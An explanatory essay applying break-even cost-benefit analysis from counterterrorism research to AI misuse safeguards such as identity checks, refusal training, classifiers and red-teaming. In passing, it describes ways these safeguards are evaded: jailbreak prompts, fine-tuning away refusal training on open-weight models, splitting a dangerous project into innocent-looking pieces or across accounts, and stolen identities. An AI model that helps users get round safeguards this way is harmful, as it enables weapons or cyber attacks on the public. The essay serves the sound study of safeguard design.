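# Break-even cost-effectiveness analysis for AI misuse safeguards

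## What misuse safeguards do and what a break-even analysis asks

A misuse safeguard is a measure that makes it harder to use an AI model to cause deliberate harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines safeguards more narrowly, as technical interventions by developers that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The broader definition also includes identity checks, which are as much administrative as technical.

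Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. Break-even cost-effectiveness analysis is a way to judge whether they are worth it when nobody knows how likely an attack is. The analyst works out how likely an attack would have to be for the safeguard to justify its cost. Much of the method's vocabulary for deliberate attacks comes from studies of counterterrorism spending.

### Where each safeguard can stop an attacker

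Suppose someone wants a commercial AI model's help in making a pathogen. They need an account, they have to send a request, the model has to produce a useful answer, and the answer has to reach them. Safeguards act at different steps.

The first safeguard is an identity check, often called KYC after the "know your customer" rules in banking. The company verifies who a user is, and sometimes why they need access, before giving access to the model or its more sensitive abilities. Individuals verifying their identity with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, need a physical government photo ID and a phone for a possible live selfie, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone verifying for an organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Security professionals who apply for looser restrictions must describe their work and attest to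 certain security controls, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. An identity check can stop an attacker before the first request, and it may deter people who don't want their name attached to their requests. Attackers can get past it with stolen identities, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, points out in its taxonomy of biological safeguards. An attacker with a clean record and a plausible job could presumably pass it too.

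Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Developers typically do this in two ways. They train the model to imitate sample answers to requests, some of which are refusals. They also have people compare several of the model's answers, and use these preferences as a reward signal for further training. The Frontier Model Forum describes these methods as changing surface behavior but not the underlying capabilities, so the model keeps its dangerous knowledge. A cleverly built prompt (a jailbreak) can get around the refusal, and anyone able to train the model further can undo the refusal training. This makes refusal training weakest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

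A classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, which gives the developer two more chances to stop an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, which the company judged capable of significantly helping someone develop a biological weapon. When a classifier flags a request or answer, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, and the user gets a weaker answer. To build the classifier, the developers write rules about what to allow, produce training examples from those rules, and train on the examples. They also decide how much very probably harmless material to block as a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as students. Attackers can respond by splitting a dangerous project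 into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts, so some developers also watch for suspicious patterns of use over time.

In red-teaming, paid outsiders or the company's own staff try to defeat a safeguard so that the developer can measure its weaknesses and fix them. Before it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic commissioned tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards from two outside organizations, plus automated tests by the security firm Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Finding one would have protected people only once Anthropic had retrained something, tightened access or held back the release. In a break-even calculation, the benefit of red-teaming therefore comes entirely from the fixes it prompts.

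Companies combine these measures. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the model's protections, which include training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity, and tighter limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities. Combining measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. A classifier adds little if the trick that defeats the refusal training also defeats the classifier.

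### What safeguards cost, and who pays

The company pays the staff who write the rules, train the classifiers, review suspicious accounts and test the safeguards by trying to break them. It also pays for computing, since a classifier has to run on all traffic to find the small fraction that is dangerous. Users get slower answers and probably pay higher prices.

When a company delays a model to improve its safeguards, it loses sales, and users lose whatever they would have done with the model. A company can shorten the delay by blocking more legitimate use at launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate many legitimate users, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by "weeks or months". In effect, people with questions about their lab results could not use the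 model for them so that programmers did not have to wait. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, but professional biology research stayed blocked.

A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, and the person who made the request bears most of the loss. Some of these people are defenders, such as those who patch software or develop vaccines, and a safeguard that slows their work could even add to the risk it is meant to reduce. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this tradeoff for open-weight releases, where sophisticated users can remove default safeguards but opportunists may not bother. In the model, safeguards are worth including if the opportunistic misuse they deter, plus any reduction in irreversible harm, outweighs the slowed defensive work and the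 other benefits users give up.

It is harder to put a dollar value on lost privacy. Users who go through an identity check hand over documents and images of their faces, which in Anthropic's case an outside vendor, Persona, collects and holds. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic's revised privacy policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, allows it to ask users of its consumer plans for such checks but does not apply to business subscriptions. Monitoring also reduces privacy, since finding patterns of misuse requires some record of what people typed. Anthropic worked with more than 100 business customers on a system that keeps those records in the customer's own cloud storage, which suggests that the customers cared a good deal about privacy.

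A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will get a different answer from one that counts everybody's, because most victims of a serious attack would be outside the company. Lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers would pass some of the damage back to it, but perhaps only a small part, and managers can easily underrate even that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same incentive in data protection, where the costs are immediate and visible while the benefits are mostly losses that did not happen, so anyone judged on short-term results will under-invest.

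A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits can also block too much. If a hospital loses a week of work to a false refusal, the company loses at most the hospital's business. Some of the company's costs are also not costs to society. When an annoyed customer moves to a competitor whose product is just as good and safe, the competitor gains the revenue the company loses. An analyst working for the public should therefore count users' losses and leave out sales that only move from one company to another.

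### Expected loss and the value of a statistical life

The benefit side starts from expected loss, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the damage it would do. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) uses the example of a dangerous curve in a road. The analyst estimates the chance of an accident each year, the harm from an accident, and how far a measure would reduce either one. A warning sign makes accidents less likely, and a crash barrier makes them less harmful. The sign or barrier is worth putting up if the product of the three estimates exceeds its cost.

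For AI misuse, let p be the expected number of attacks a year that would succeed with no safeguards. When p is small, it is close to the yearly probability of one such attack. Let D be the loss from one attack. The expected yearly loss is then

L = p × D.

If a safeguard removes a share R of that loss, its benefit is R × L. If C is its yearly cost, including the costs to users, it breaks even when

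R × L = C.

The words "with no safeguards" matter. A count of the attacks that succeed today, with safeguards running, would understate p.

To include both deaths and property damage in D, the analyst needs a money value for deaths. Governments use the value of a statistical life, the amount they put on preventing one expected death. The name misleadingly suggests a price on a particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $142 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

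The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current US value of a statistical life as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department revises the number as prices and real incomes change.

Most studies behind the value of a statistical life look at common dangers such as workplace and car accidents, so the figure may not fit a terrorist attack. Mueller and Stewart cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security that settled on about $7 million in 2013 dollars and suggested that the value might be doubled for risks people dread and cannot control. The doubled value already includes much of the indirect harm of an attack, including the emotional harm, so an analyst who adds those harms separately will count them twice. Not every agency converts health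 into money. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency is abandoning its longstanding practice of doing so when it sets air pollution limits.

### Solving for the unknown probability

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well for road safety because there are records of past accidents and drivers are not trying to crash. Neither condition holds for a deliberate, large-scale attack aided by an AI model. There is almost no record of such attacks from which to estimate p, and a year without one could mean either that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried. Attackers also adapt, and someone blocked by one model's safeguards can move to another model, tool or method (displacement), so even a good historical record could mislead.

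Terrorism analysts had the same problem. Mueller and Stewart recount that in 2010 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk models. The committee found that the models for natural hazards were based on extensive data and empirical validation, but it found no methods adequate to support the department's spending decisions on terrorism.

If informed guesses of p range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 a year, the estimated benefit varies by a factor of a thousand, and a determined analyst can justify or reject nearly any safeguard by choosing p to suit.

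Break-even analysis rearranges the equation so that the unknown comes out at the end:

p = C / (R × D).

A break-even analysis uses the four inputs in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014), which are the cost of a measure, the share of risk it removes, the likelihood of an attack (p), and the consequences of an attack. With any three of these, an analyst can solve for the fourth. Solving for p gives the likelihood at which the measure breaks even, not an estimate of how likely an attack is. People who can't agree on a value for p may still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends the same exercise to federal regulators as an aid to judgment, under the name "threshold analysis".

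Take a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and removes 20% of the risk of an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage. Preventing one such attack for certain would be worth $10 billion, so removing a fifth of the risk is worth $2 billion multiplied by p. Setting this equal to the cost gives

p = $50 million / (0.20 × $10 billion) = 0.025,

or 2.5% a year. The safeguard pays for itself if, without safeguards, such attacks would succeed more often than about once in 40 years.

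At $14.2 million per life, $10 billion is equivalent to about 700 deaths with no other damage. Some readers may find it easier to judge whether an attack is plausible when its scale is given in deaths rather than billions of dollars. The $10 billion is an average over attacks of very different sizes, and it is hard to estimate if rare, very large attacks account for much of the expected harm (a fat tail).

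The analyst can also use the same numbers to calculate the critical risk reduction, C / L, which is the smallest share of L that the safeguard must remove to justify its cost. If the analyst assumes that p is 1%, then L is $100 million a year and the critical risk reduction is 50%, well above the safeguard's 20%.

The threshold also depends on whose costs and losses the analysis counts. Suppose the $50 million is only the company's bill, and false refusals cost users another $50 million a year. For society, the break-even p doubles to 5%. Suppose also that the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, or $1 billion, through lawsuits and lost business. Counting only that loss and its own $50 million in costs, the company breaks even at p = 25%. If the true value of p is between 5% and 25%, the safeguard's expected benefits exceed its costs for society but not for the company.

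## How counterterrorism analysts calculate a break-even point

Counterterrorism researchers have used both forms of break-even analysis. They solved for the critical risk reduction when analyzing passport rules at US land borders, and for the attack probability when analyzing three US airline security measures.

### Passport rules at the land borders

In 2007, US citizens could still drive home from Canada or Mexico without a passport. A 2004 law required the Secretary of Homeland Security to plan a more reliable check of travelers' identity and citizenship, and US Customs and Border Protection proposed requiring a passport, a new passport card or a trusted-traveler card. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) calculated how much terrorism the rule would have to prevent to break even. The two researchers, both at the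 RAND Corporation, did the work under a subcontract from Industrial Economics, a consulting firm working for the agency.

The analysts expressed the break-even point as a critical risk reduction, C / L, where C is the rule's yearly cost and L is the expected yearly loss from terrorism without the rule. If C is larger than L, the result is above 100%, and the rule costs more than all the damage it could prevent.

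For C, LaTourrette and Willis used Industrial Economics' estimate of $360 million a year for the agency's preferred version of the rule. The estimate includes what travelers would pay for documents and what the government would spend on card technology and extra inspections. It also counts the lost value of trips that people would give up rather than buy a document. For example, if someone would have paid up to $100 for a day trip across the border that costs $60, they lose $40 of value by staying home. Economists call that $40 lost consumer surplus and count it as a cost of the rule, though it doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The estimate leaves out any wider damage to trade with Canada and Mexico.

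For L, they used a model that the firm Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. It covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. Twice a year, experts judge what terrorists intend and are capable of, and physical models of the attacks supply the damage. In the standard estimate, an average year brings 450 deaths, about 8,350 injuries, and $1.3 billion of property damage and interrupted business. At $3 million per death, the deaths add $1.35 billion, and the injuries add about $0.1 billion, for a total of $2.7 billion. With $6 million per death and higher values for serious injuries, L rises to $5.2 billion. The critical risk reduction is therefore between

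$360 million / $5.2 billion = 7%

and

$360 million / $2.7 billion = 13%.

Because L is in the denominator, halving it doubles the requirement, to between 14% and 26%, and doubling it cuts the requirement to between 3.5% and 6.6%. LaTourrette and Willis's highest figure, 35%, combines the halved L with a method that values casualties only by medical costs and lost work. All of this variation comes from L, and uncertainty about the rule's cost would widen the range by roughly another factor of two.

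There is some reason to doubt the model's average of 450 deaths a year. Mueller and Stewart count 19 Americans killed by Islamist terrorists in the United States in the twelve years after September 11, 2001. The average includes a small chance of a catastrophe, so twelve years with few deaths does not refute it. But if the true L is a tenth of the lower estimate, or $270 million, the rule could not pay for itself even if it ended terrorism in the United States.

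LaTourrette and Willis did not estimate how much the rule would reduce terrorism risk. A document check at land borders does not stop attackers who already live in the country, arrive by air or carry valid papers, so removing around a tenth of all US terrorism risk seems difficult. However, the required reduction is probably somewhat lower than 7 to 13%, because the insurance model leaves out government buildings, victims who were not at work, and indirect economic losses, all of which would raise L.

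### Cockpit barriers, armed pilots and air marshals

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, solved for the attack probability. They considered one kind of attack, in which hijackers take over an airliner and crash it into a building, and three measures against it:

- Secondary barriers are lightweight gates that the crew puts up between the cabin and the cockpit whenever a pilot opens the cockpit door in flight. Equipping about 6,000 US aircraft would cost $13.5 million a year, spread over the 20-year life of an aircraft.
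- Armed pilots are volunteers who carry guns under a federal program that costs $22 million a year.
- Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year, of which about $250 million is revenue that airlines lose by giving them free seats, usually in first class.

Stewart and Mueller assumed that a successful attack would cost $50 billion. The attacks of September 11 cost up to $200 billion, mostly because of the two planes that hit the World Trade Center, so $100 billion is a high estimate for one plane. A repeat of the attack on the Pentagon might cost $10 billion.

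To estimate the share of risk that each measure removes, they first needed to know how much the existing security already stopped. If layer 1 stops a share r₁ of attackers, a share 1 − r₁ gets past it to face layer 2, and so on. If the layers work independently of one another, the share of attacks that they stop together is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

Eleven layers apply before a hijacker boards, including intelligence work, the no-fly list and the airport checkpoint. Stewart and Mueller assumed that each stops only 10% of hijackers, so together they stop

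1 − 0.9¹¹ = 69%.

They chose a low number on purpose, since other researchers had put checkpoint screening alone at 50% or better. In the air, they assumed that passengers stop 5% of the remaining hijackers, the flight crew 10%, law enforcement officers who happen to be aboard 1%, and the hardened cockpit door 75%. All the existing layers together then stop

1 − (0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25) = 93%.

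Without the three measures, the total risk reduction is already 93%, so they can add at most 7 percentage points. Stewart and Mueller assumed that a secondary barrier works as well as the hardened door, which raises the total to 98%, a gain of 5 points. They assumed that an armed pilot or an air marshal nearly always stops a hijacking when aboard. With armed pilots on 25% of flights, the gain is 1.6 points, which they rounded to 2. Marshals fly on perhaps 5% of flights, but Stewart and Mueller doubled this to 10% in case intelligence sends them to the riskier ones. The resulting gain is 0.6 points, which they rounded up to 1.

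The break-even formula, p = C / (R × D), then gives

- secondary barriers: $13.5 million / (0.05 × $50 billion) = 0.5% a year, or one attack in about 200 years
- armed pilots: $22 million / (0.02 × $50 billion) = about 2% a year
- air marshals: $1.2 billion / (0.01 × $50 billion) = 2.4 attacks a year.

Stewart and Mueller concluded that the barriers and the armed pilots are probably worth their cost and that the marshals are not. They report that this ranking would hold even if the barriers and armed pilots cost twice as much and the marshals cost half as much.

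### Using the same baseline for p and R

The break-even figures are less robust than the ranking because p is easy to misread. Stewart and Mueller define p as the likelihood of a successful attack if the measure in question were not in place. Taken literally, this definition assumes that all the other layers are still in place, so p covers only attacks that get past them. But the 5-point gain from barriers is a share of all attempts, including the 93% that the other layers stop.

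Of every 1,000 hijackings that would succeed without security, the existing layers would stop about 934, and 66 would get through. Barriers would stop 75% of those 66, or about 50, which is 5% of the original 1,000. An analyst calculates the same benefit by multiplying 5% by the number of all attempts or 75% by the number that get past the other layers. Multiplying 5% by the smaller number understates the benefit by a factor of about fifteen, and multiplying 75% by the larger number overstates it by the same factor.

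The table compares the published results with a recalculation in which both p and R refer to attacks that get past the other layers.

| Measure | Gain as a share of all attempts | Published break-even point | Share stopped of attacks that get past the other layers | Break-even point using that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | 5% | 0.5% a year | 75% | 0.04% a year |
| Armed pilots | 2% | 2% a year | 25% | 0.2% a year |
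| Air marshals | 1% | 2.4 attacks a year | 10% | 24% a year |

Apart from rounding, the published figures are still correct as the number of hijackings a year that would have to succeed in a world without any of these layers. The formula L = p × D uses the same baseline, since p counts attacks that would succeed with no safeguards. Someone who reads 2.4 as the number of hijackings a year that would get past everything except the marshals will reject the marshals too quickly, because at that rate the decade without a hijacking after 2001 would have been close to impossible. At 24% a year, a decade without one would happen by luck about one time in ten, so the quiet decade is only moderate evidence that the marshals cost too much.

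A better argument against the marshals is that most of their budget adds little once the cheaper measures are in place. Stewart and Mueller consider a package that installs the barriers, doubles the budget for armed pilots and cuts the marshals' budget by 75%. Reversing that cut would cost another $900 million a year and stop an extra 0.1% of all attempts. To justify that cost, there would have to be about 18 hijacking attempts a year that would succeed without any security.

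The same mismatch appears in Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. They examine the $75 billion a year that the United States added to its domestic security spending after September 11. They assume that older measures and a more vigilant public remove 50% of the risk and that the new spending removes another 45%. For attacks that would each do $100 million of damage, they calculate

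$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year.

But they define p as the likelihood of a successful attack without the new measures, which means with the old ones still in place. The new spending stops 45 out of every 50 attacks that the old measures let through, or 90%, so the break-even point falls to 833 a year. That is still more than two a day, so their conclusion that the spending was excessive holds by a wide margin. In their 2014 article, Mueller and Stewart avoid the problem by counting the attacks that would occur "in the absence of all counterterrorism measures".

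The error grows as the older measures stop more attacks. It is a factor of two here, where they stop half, and would be a factor of 100 if they stopped 99%.

### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. If each of the eleven pre-boarding layers stops a random tenth of the hijackers who reach it, together they stop 69%. But if they would all stop the same tenth, perhaps the careless ones, they stop only 10%, and one layer would do as well as eleven.

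Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that the layers may not be independent. In their example, one layer helps another, because better screening keeps guns off the plane and so gives a marshal a better chance against the hijackers. They also describe how several layers could fail at once. RTCA, a body that studied cockpit security, found that a trained and armed team could conceivably take the cockpit within seconds when a pilot opens the door in flight. The hardened door would be open, the passengers would have no time to work out what was happening, and a marshal might not react fast enough. Secondary barriers are meant to protect the cockpit while the door is open, so the formula probably undervalues them.

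Stewart and Mueller account for uncertainty by varying the inputs. When they halve the detection rate of every pre-boarding layer to 5%, the gain from barriers rises from 5 points to 9, and the three measures stay in the same order. This supports the ranking, but assuming weaker layers is only a rough substitute for modeling how the layers fail together.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers respond to security measures, and a calculation that covers only one kind of attack can miss this. The best-known evidence comes from *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), in which the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking became more common. An analyst who counted only hijackings would have overstated the detectors' benefit.

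Security at one target sometimes diverts an attack to a place where it does less damage. *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations* (Ellig, Guiora and McKenzie, 2006) describes a suicide bomber who planned to attack a Tel Aviv shopping mall in 1996. He saw more guards than usual at the entrance and blew himself up at a street intersection instead, which did terrible harm but less than a bomb inside the mall would have done. The guards prevented the mall owners' entire loss, but reduced the city's loss only by the difference in harm between the two locations.

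LaTourrette and Willis define L as the loss from all terrorism in the country partly for this reason. An attack that moves from one target to another still counts in L, so a measure that only displaces attacks gets an R close to zero. They contrast this with an analysis that picks a single scenario and divides the cost of the rule by the loss from one attack. In the insurance model, a nuclear detonation costs $42 billion on average. At a yearly cost of $425 million, the passport rule would break even by preventing one such detonation every 100 years. In the model's worst case, a $625 billion loss, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough. Almost any rule can pass this test if its supporters choose the scenario, and the test ignores bombers who find another way in.

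Stewart and Mueller think critics overrate terrorists' ability to adapt. They cite Michael Kenney, who interviewed dozens of officials and intelligence agents and concluded that Islamist militants in Britain and Spain plan badly and learn slowly. Yet in 2014 Mueller and Stewart also argued that a dedicated terrorist whom security kept away from one target would have little trouble finding another. Both claims can be true, because switching to an unguarded target takes little skill, as does switching to another AI model after being blocked from one. But if terrorists can switch targets that easily, their poor planning and slow learning are not much of a reason to ignore adaptation.

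Ignoring the possibility that attackers will switch targets usually makes a measure look better than it is. Correcting for this would therefore probably do little to weaken Stewart and Mueller's negative verdict on air marshals. It could weaken their positive verdict on cockpit barriers, because hijackers who give up on cockpits could attack something else.

### Losses that are hard to price

A terrorist attack causes fear and grief, and it can lead governments to restrict people's freedom. An analyst who can't put a money value on these can still solve for the value they would need to have. Suppose that one hijacking every hundred years would get past all the other layers, and that air marshals would stop 10% of those. For the marshals to break even at $1.2 billion a year, an attack would have to cost

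$1.2 billion / (0.10 × 0.01) = $1.2 trillion.

Stewart and Mueller's $50 billion already covers deaths, property damage and economic disruption. The unpriced harms would have to be worth another $1.15 trillion. That seems far too much for fear alone, but an attack can also set off a war. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States $150 billion in 2009 alone. Mueller and Stewart leave such costs out of their main estimates and argue that people who worry about overreaction should work on preventing it directly.

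Security measures have hidden costs. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays at US airports push enough short-haul passengers onto the roads to cause about 500 extra traffic deaths a year, a loss they value at $3.2 billion. An analyst who counts reduced fear as a benefit of airport security but leaves these deaths out of its costs will get a break-even point that is too low.

### Break-even analysis in US rulemaking

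The US government requires agencies to compare the costs and benefits of proposed regulations, but security agencies often can't estimate the benefits. The passport study was an attempt to get around this problem for an actual rule. LaTourrette and Willis acknowledge the method's main limitation, which is that it shows how much a rule must reduce risk but not whether it will. They suggest finding out by evaluating existing programs, building models or asking experts. Only program evaluations provide empirical evidence, and they are slow when attacks are rare.

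Agencies have often not tried to estimate how much their security measures reduce risk. After an extensive search of the Department of Homeland Security's reports and documents, Mueller and Stewart found only one published reference to a numerical estimate of risk reduction. They also found no sign that the department had done a cost-benefit study of its full-body airport scanners, which cost $1.2 billion a year, although the Government Accountability Office had called such a study important. An agency that publishes a critical risk reduction also needs to estimate the actual reduction to judge whether the measure breaks even.

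Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, argues in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that agencies should quantify what they can and then ask how large the remaining benefits would have to be to justify the rule. One of his examples is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected it to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. By Sunstein's reckoning, the measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short on most reasonable assumptions. The department went ahead anyway, citing benefits it could not measure. Many of the victims are very young children, and sometimes a parent backs over them. With break-even analysis, regulators can replace a vague appeal to such considerations with the more definite question of whether they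 are worth $200 million.

Officials might use break-even analysis to approve whatever they already wanted to do, so Sunstein proposes some constraints. An agency may be able to set upper or lower bounds on the unknown benefit, as Stewart and Mueller did when they put the loss from a hijacked plane between $10 billion and $100 billion. It can also look for similar cases in which someone has already assigned a value, such as the value of a statistical life. If neither is possible, it should say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified. The final decision may then be little more than a hunch, but other people can see what the hunch is about and argue with it. In an article on financial regulation, where agencies face similar gaps in knowledge, Sunstein concedes that break-even analysis falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis but maintains that agencies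 can still use it to test whether a measure would do more good than harm.

The benefits of a recently proposed cybersecurity rule are also hard to estimate. CISA (2024), the US agency responsible for cybersecurity and infrastructure, proposed that organizations in critical industries report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. It estimated the cost to industry and government at $244.7 million a year. If a major cyberattack does $1 billion of damage, the rule breaks even by preventing about one every four years. It is hard to say whether the rule would do that, because a report arrives after the attack it describes. The report can only help if the government uses it to warn other potential victims or disrupt the attackers, and if the government and those it warns act in time.

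Even the cost is uncertain. In CISA's main estimate, industry would spend about $1.44 billion over the period to 2033, including about $1.06 billion on reading the rule. Organizations that the rule doesn't cover would bear $432 million of the total, since many would have to read it to find that out. CISA's high estimate for industry is more than twice its main one, and using it would raise the total cost and the break-even point by about two-thirds. The rule was still awaiting White House review as of November 10, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

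## Adapting the calculation to AI safeguards

Unlike a cockpit barrier, which barely burdens passengers, a classifier on a popular AI model may block millions of legitimate requests a year. An attacker it blocks can also easily switch to another company's model. To account for both problems, an analyst can split the risk reduction R and the cost C into parts.

### The break-even formula for an AI safeguard

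Let b be the share of attackers whom a safeguard blocks, and s the share of those blocked attackers who succeed anyway by another route. The safeguard then removes b × (1 − s) of the expected loss L. On the cost side, let K be the company's direct spending in a year, N the number of false refusals, and V the value that a user loses in each one. The safeguard breaks even when

L × b × (1 − s) = K + N × V.

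The safeguard in the first worked example cost the company $50 million a year and its users another $50 million, and it removed 20% of the risk of a $10 billion attack. The users' loss could come from 10 million false refusals at $5 each. The 20% could come from a safeguard that blocks 40% of attackers, half of whom succeed some other way. The break-even p is 5% a year, as before. If 90% of the blocked attackers succeed some other way, the safeguard removes only 4% of the risk, and the break-even p rises to 25%. A company can count the requests it blocks but rarely learns what the people who made them did next, so the share of blocked attackers who succeed some other way (s) is usually harder to estimate than the share of attackers blocked (b).

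Some blocked attackers don't need an AI model. Suppose that out of 100 would-be attackers, 10 would succeed with a model's help and 8 with only textbooks and a search engine. The model's uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, is 2 percentage points. A perfect safeguard on every AI model would prevent only 2 of the 10 attacks, so s is 80% even when no other model will help.

Both shares should be weighted by expected harm. Suppose the most skilled tenth of attackers account for 80% of L, and they all know a jailbreak for a classifier that blocks everyone else. The classifier blocks 90% of attackers, but b is only 20%.

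V is what a user loses by having to use their next-best option. Someone who rewords a question and gets an answer loses a minute. When Anthropic's system passes a flagged biology question to a weaker model, the user loses the difference in value between the two models' answers. A researcher with no substitute might lose a day's work. If a refusal slows defensive work, the analyst should subtract the resulting increase in expected loss from the safeguard's benefit.

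### Attackers who switch models

An attacker has to get past every layer of safeguards on a model, but needs to do so on only one model. Suppose five equally capable models each block 90% of attackers, and attackers who are blocked by one model try the others. If the models' failures are independent, the share of attackers who fail on all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each model blocks only 40%, the share is 1%. Both shares are higher if all five models block the same people, since someone who fails on one then fails on the rest.

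One company's safeguards can therefore be worth very little until its competitors have them too. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, L is $1 billion a year, and a safeguard that blocks 90% of attackers costs each company and its users $100 million a year. If only one company installs it, every attacker it blocks moves to the other company's model, so the safeguard prevents no losses. If both install it, the two safeguards together stop 81% of attackers, which is worth $810 million a year for a total cost of $200 million. An analyst advising a regulator should test the safeguards as a pair, because the first fails a break-even test on its own and the second passes easily only because the first is already in place.

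After September 11, scholars of infrastructure protection worried about a similar weakest-link problem, in which businesses hesitate to protect themselves because less careful neighbors could still expose them to harm. In a 2026 paper on resilience to AI accidents, RAND expects the same problem with AI risk.

The two-company example exaggerates how easy it is to switch. Some blocked attackers lose interest or run out of money, and others settle for a weaker model and fail. So s can be well below 100% even when an unprotected model is available.

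### Overlapping layers and deterrence

When a company adds a layer to a model that already has safeguards, the benefit is the marginal risk reduction, or what the new layer removes beyond what the others already remove. It shrinks when the layers fail against the same attackers. Suppose refusal training misses a share f₁ of attackers and a classifier misses a share f₂. The share that both miss is

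f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. When ρ is zero, this reduces to the product f₁f₂, as in Stewart and Mueller's calculation for aviation. The table shows the result when refusal training misses 20% and the classifier misses 10%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Attackers who get past both | Added by the classifier | Added by refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
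| 0 | 2% | 18 points | 8 points |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 14.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.67 (the maximum here) | 10% | 10 points | 0 points |

A correlation of 0.3 nearly triples the share of attackers who get past both layers and nearly doubles the break-even p for refusal training. At the maximum correlation, refusal training stops no one who gets past the classifier.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of defense for government chatbots, drawn from different fields, such as network security and aviation safety, so that they are less likely to fail together. In a theoretical analysis, Patil estimates that layering can make a successful attack 10 to 100 times less likely than with a single layer, even if the failures are somewhat correlated. In simulation, however, four of the layers together caught 72.9% of attacks, which is less than a fourfold reduction in successful attacks compared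 with no defense. Red-teamers can measure how much the layers' failures overlap on a real system by attacking each layer alone and then all of them together.

Deterrence adds to a layer's benefit, because some attackers never try. If a share d of attackers stay away and the safeguard blocks a share b of the rest, the total risk reduction is

R = (1 − s) × (d + (1 − d) × b),

assuming that deterred and blocked attackers are equally likely to succeed elsewhere. In the running example, deterring 10% of attackers raises R from 20% to 23% and lowers the break-even p from 5% to 4.3%. An identity check might get most of its benefit this way. The company's records would not show it, since someone who decides not to open an account leaves no blocked request behind. But people who give up at the sight of an ID form may be the quickest to try a model that doesn't ask for one, and s would then be higher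 for them than for other attackers.

### How long the benefit lasts

A safeguard on a company's best model is most valuable while no unprotected model is as good. Once an open-weight model catches up, blocked attackers can switch to it, so s rises. The safeguard stops covering its yearly cost when s reaches

1 − C / (L × b).

If L is $1 billion, b is 40% and C is $100 million, this level is 75%. If more than three-quarters of blocked attackers could succeed elsewhere, the company should make the safeguard cheaper, narrow it to block fewer legitimate requests, or drop it.

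Timing also matters because the safeguard costs money to build. With s at 50%, the safeguard in this example prevents $200 million of expected loss a year, which is $100 million more than it costs to run. If it cost $75 million to build, recovering that takes nine months. If an equally dangerous open-weight model appears after six months, the company and its users never recover the full cost unless the company can reuse the safeguard on its next model. It often can, which is a good reason to spread the development cost over several models.

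*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models this erosion for governments that want to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy groups. In the model, each group compares how much it values a capability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls over time as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more groups find the capability worth acquiring. A control can therefore weaken even if the policy doesn't change, because the gap widens between the number of groups that want the capability and the number the government will tolerate. Enforcement may eventually cost more than the government can sustain.

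Measures that raise the acquisition cost, such as export controls, affect groups for whom the capability is barely worth having, and delay them for a limited time. For example, if the cost halves every six months, a control that doubles it delays each group by six months, and one that quadruples it delays each group by a year. Sytsma argues that governments can extend the delay by using enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of groups to watch increases.

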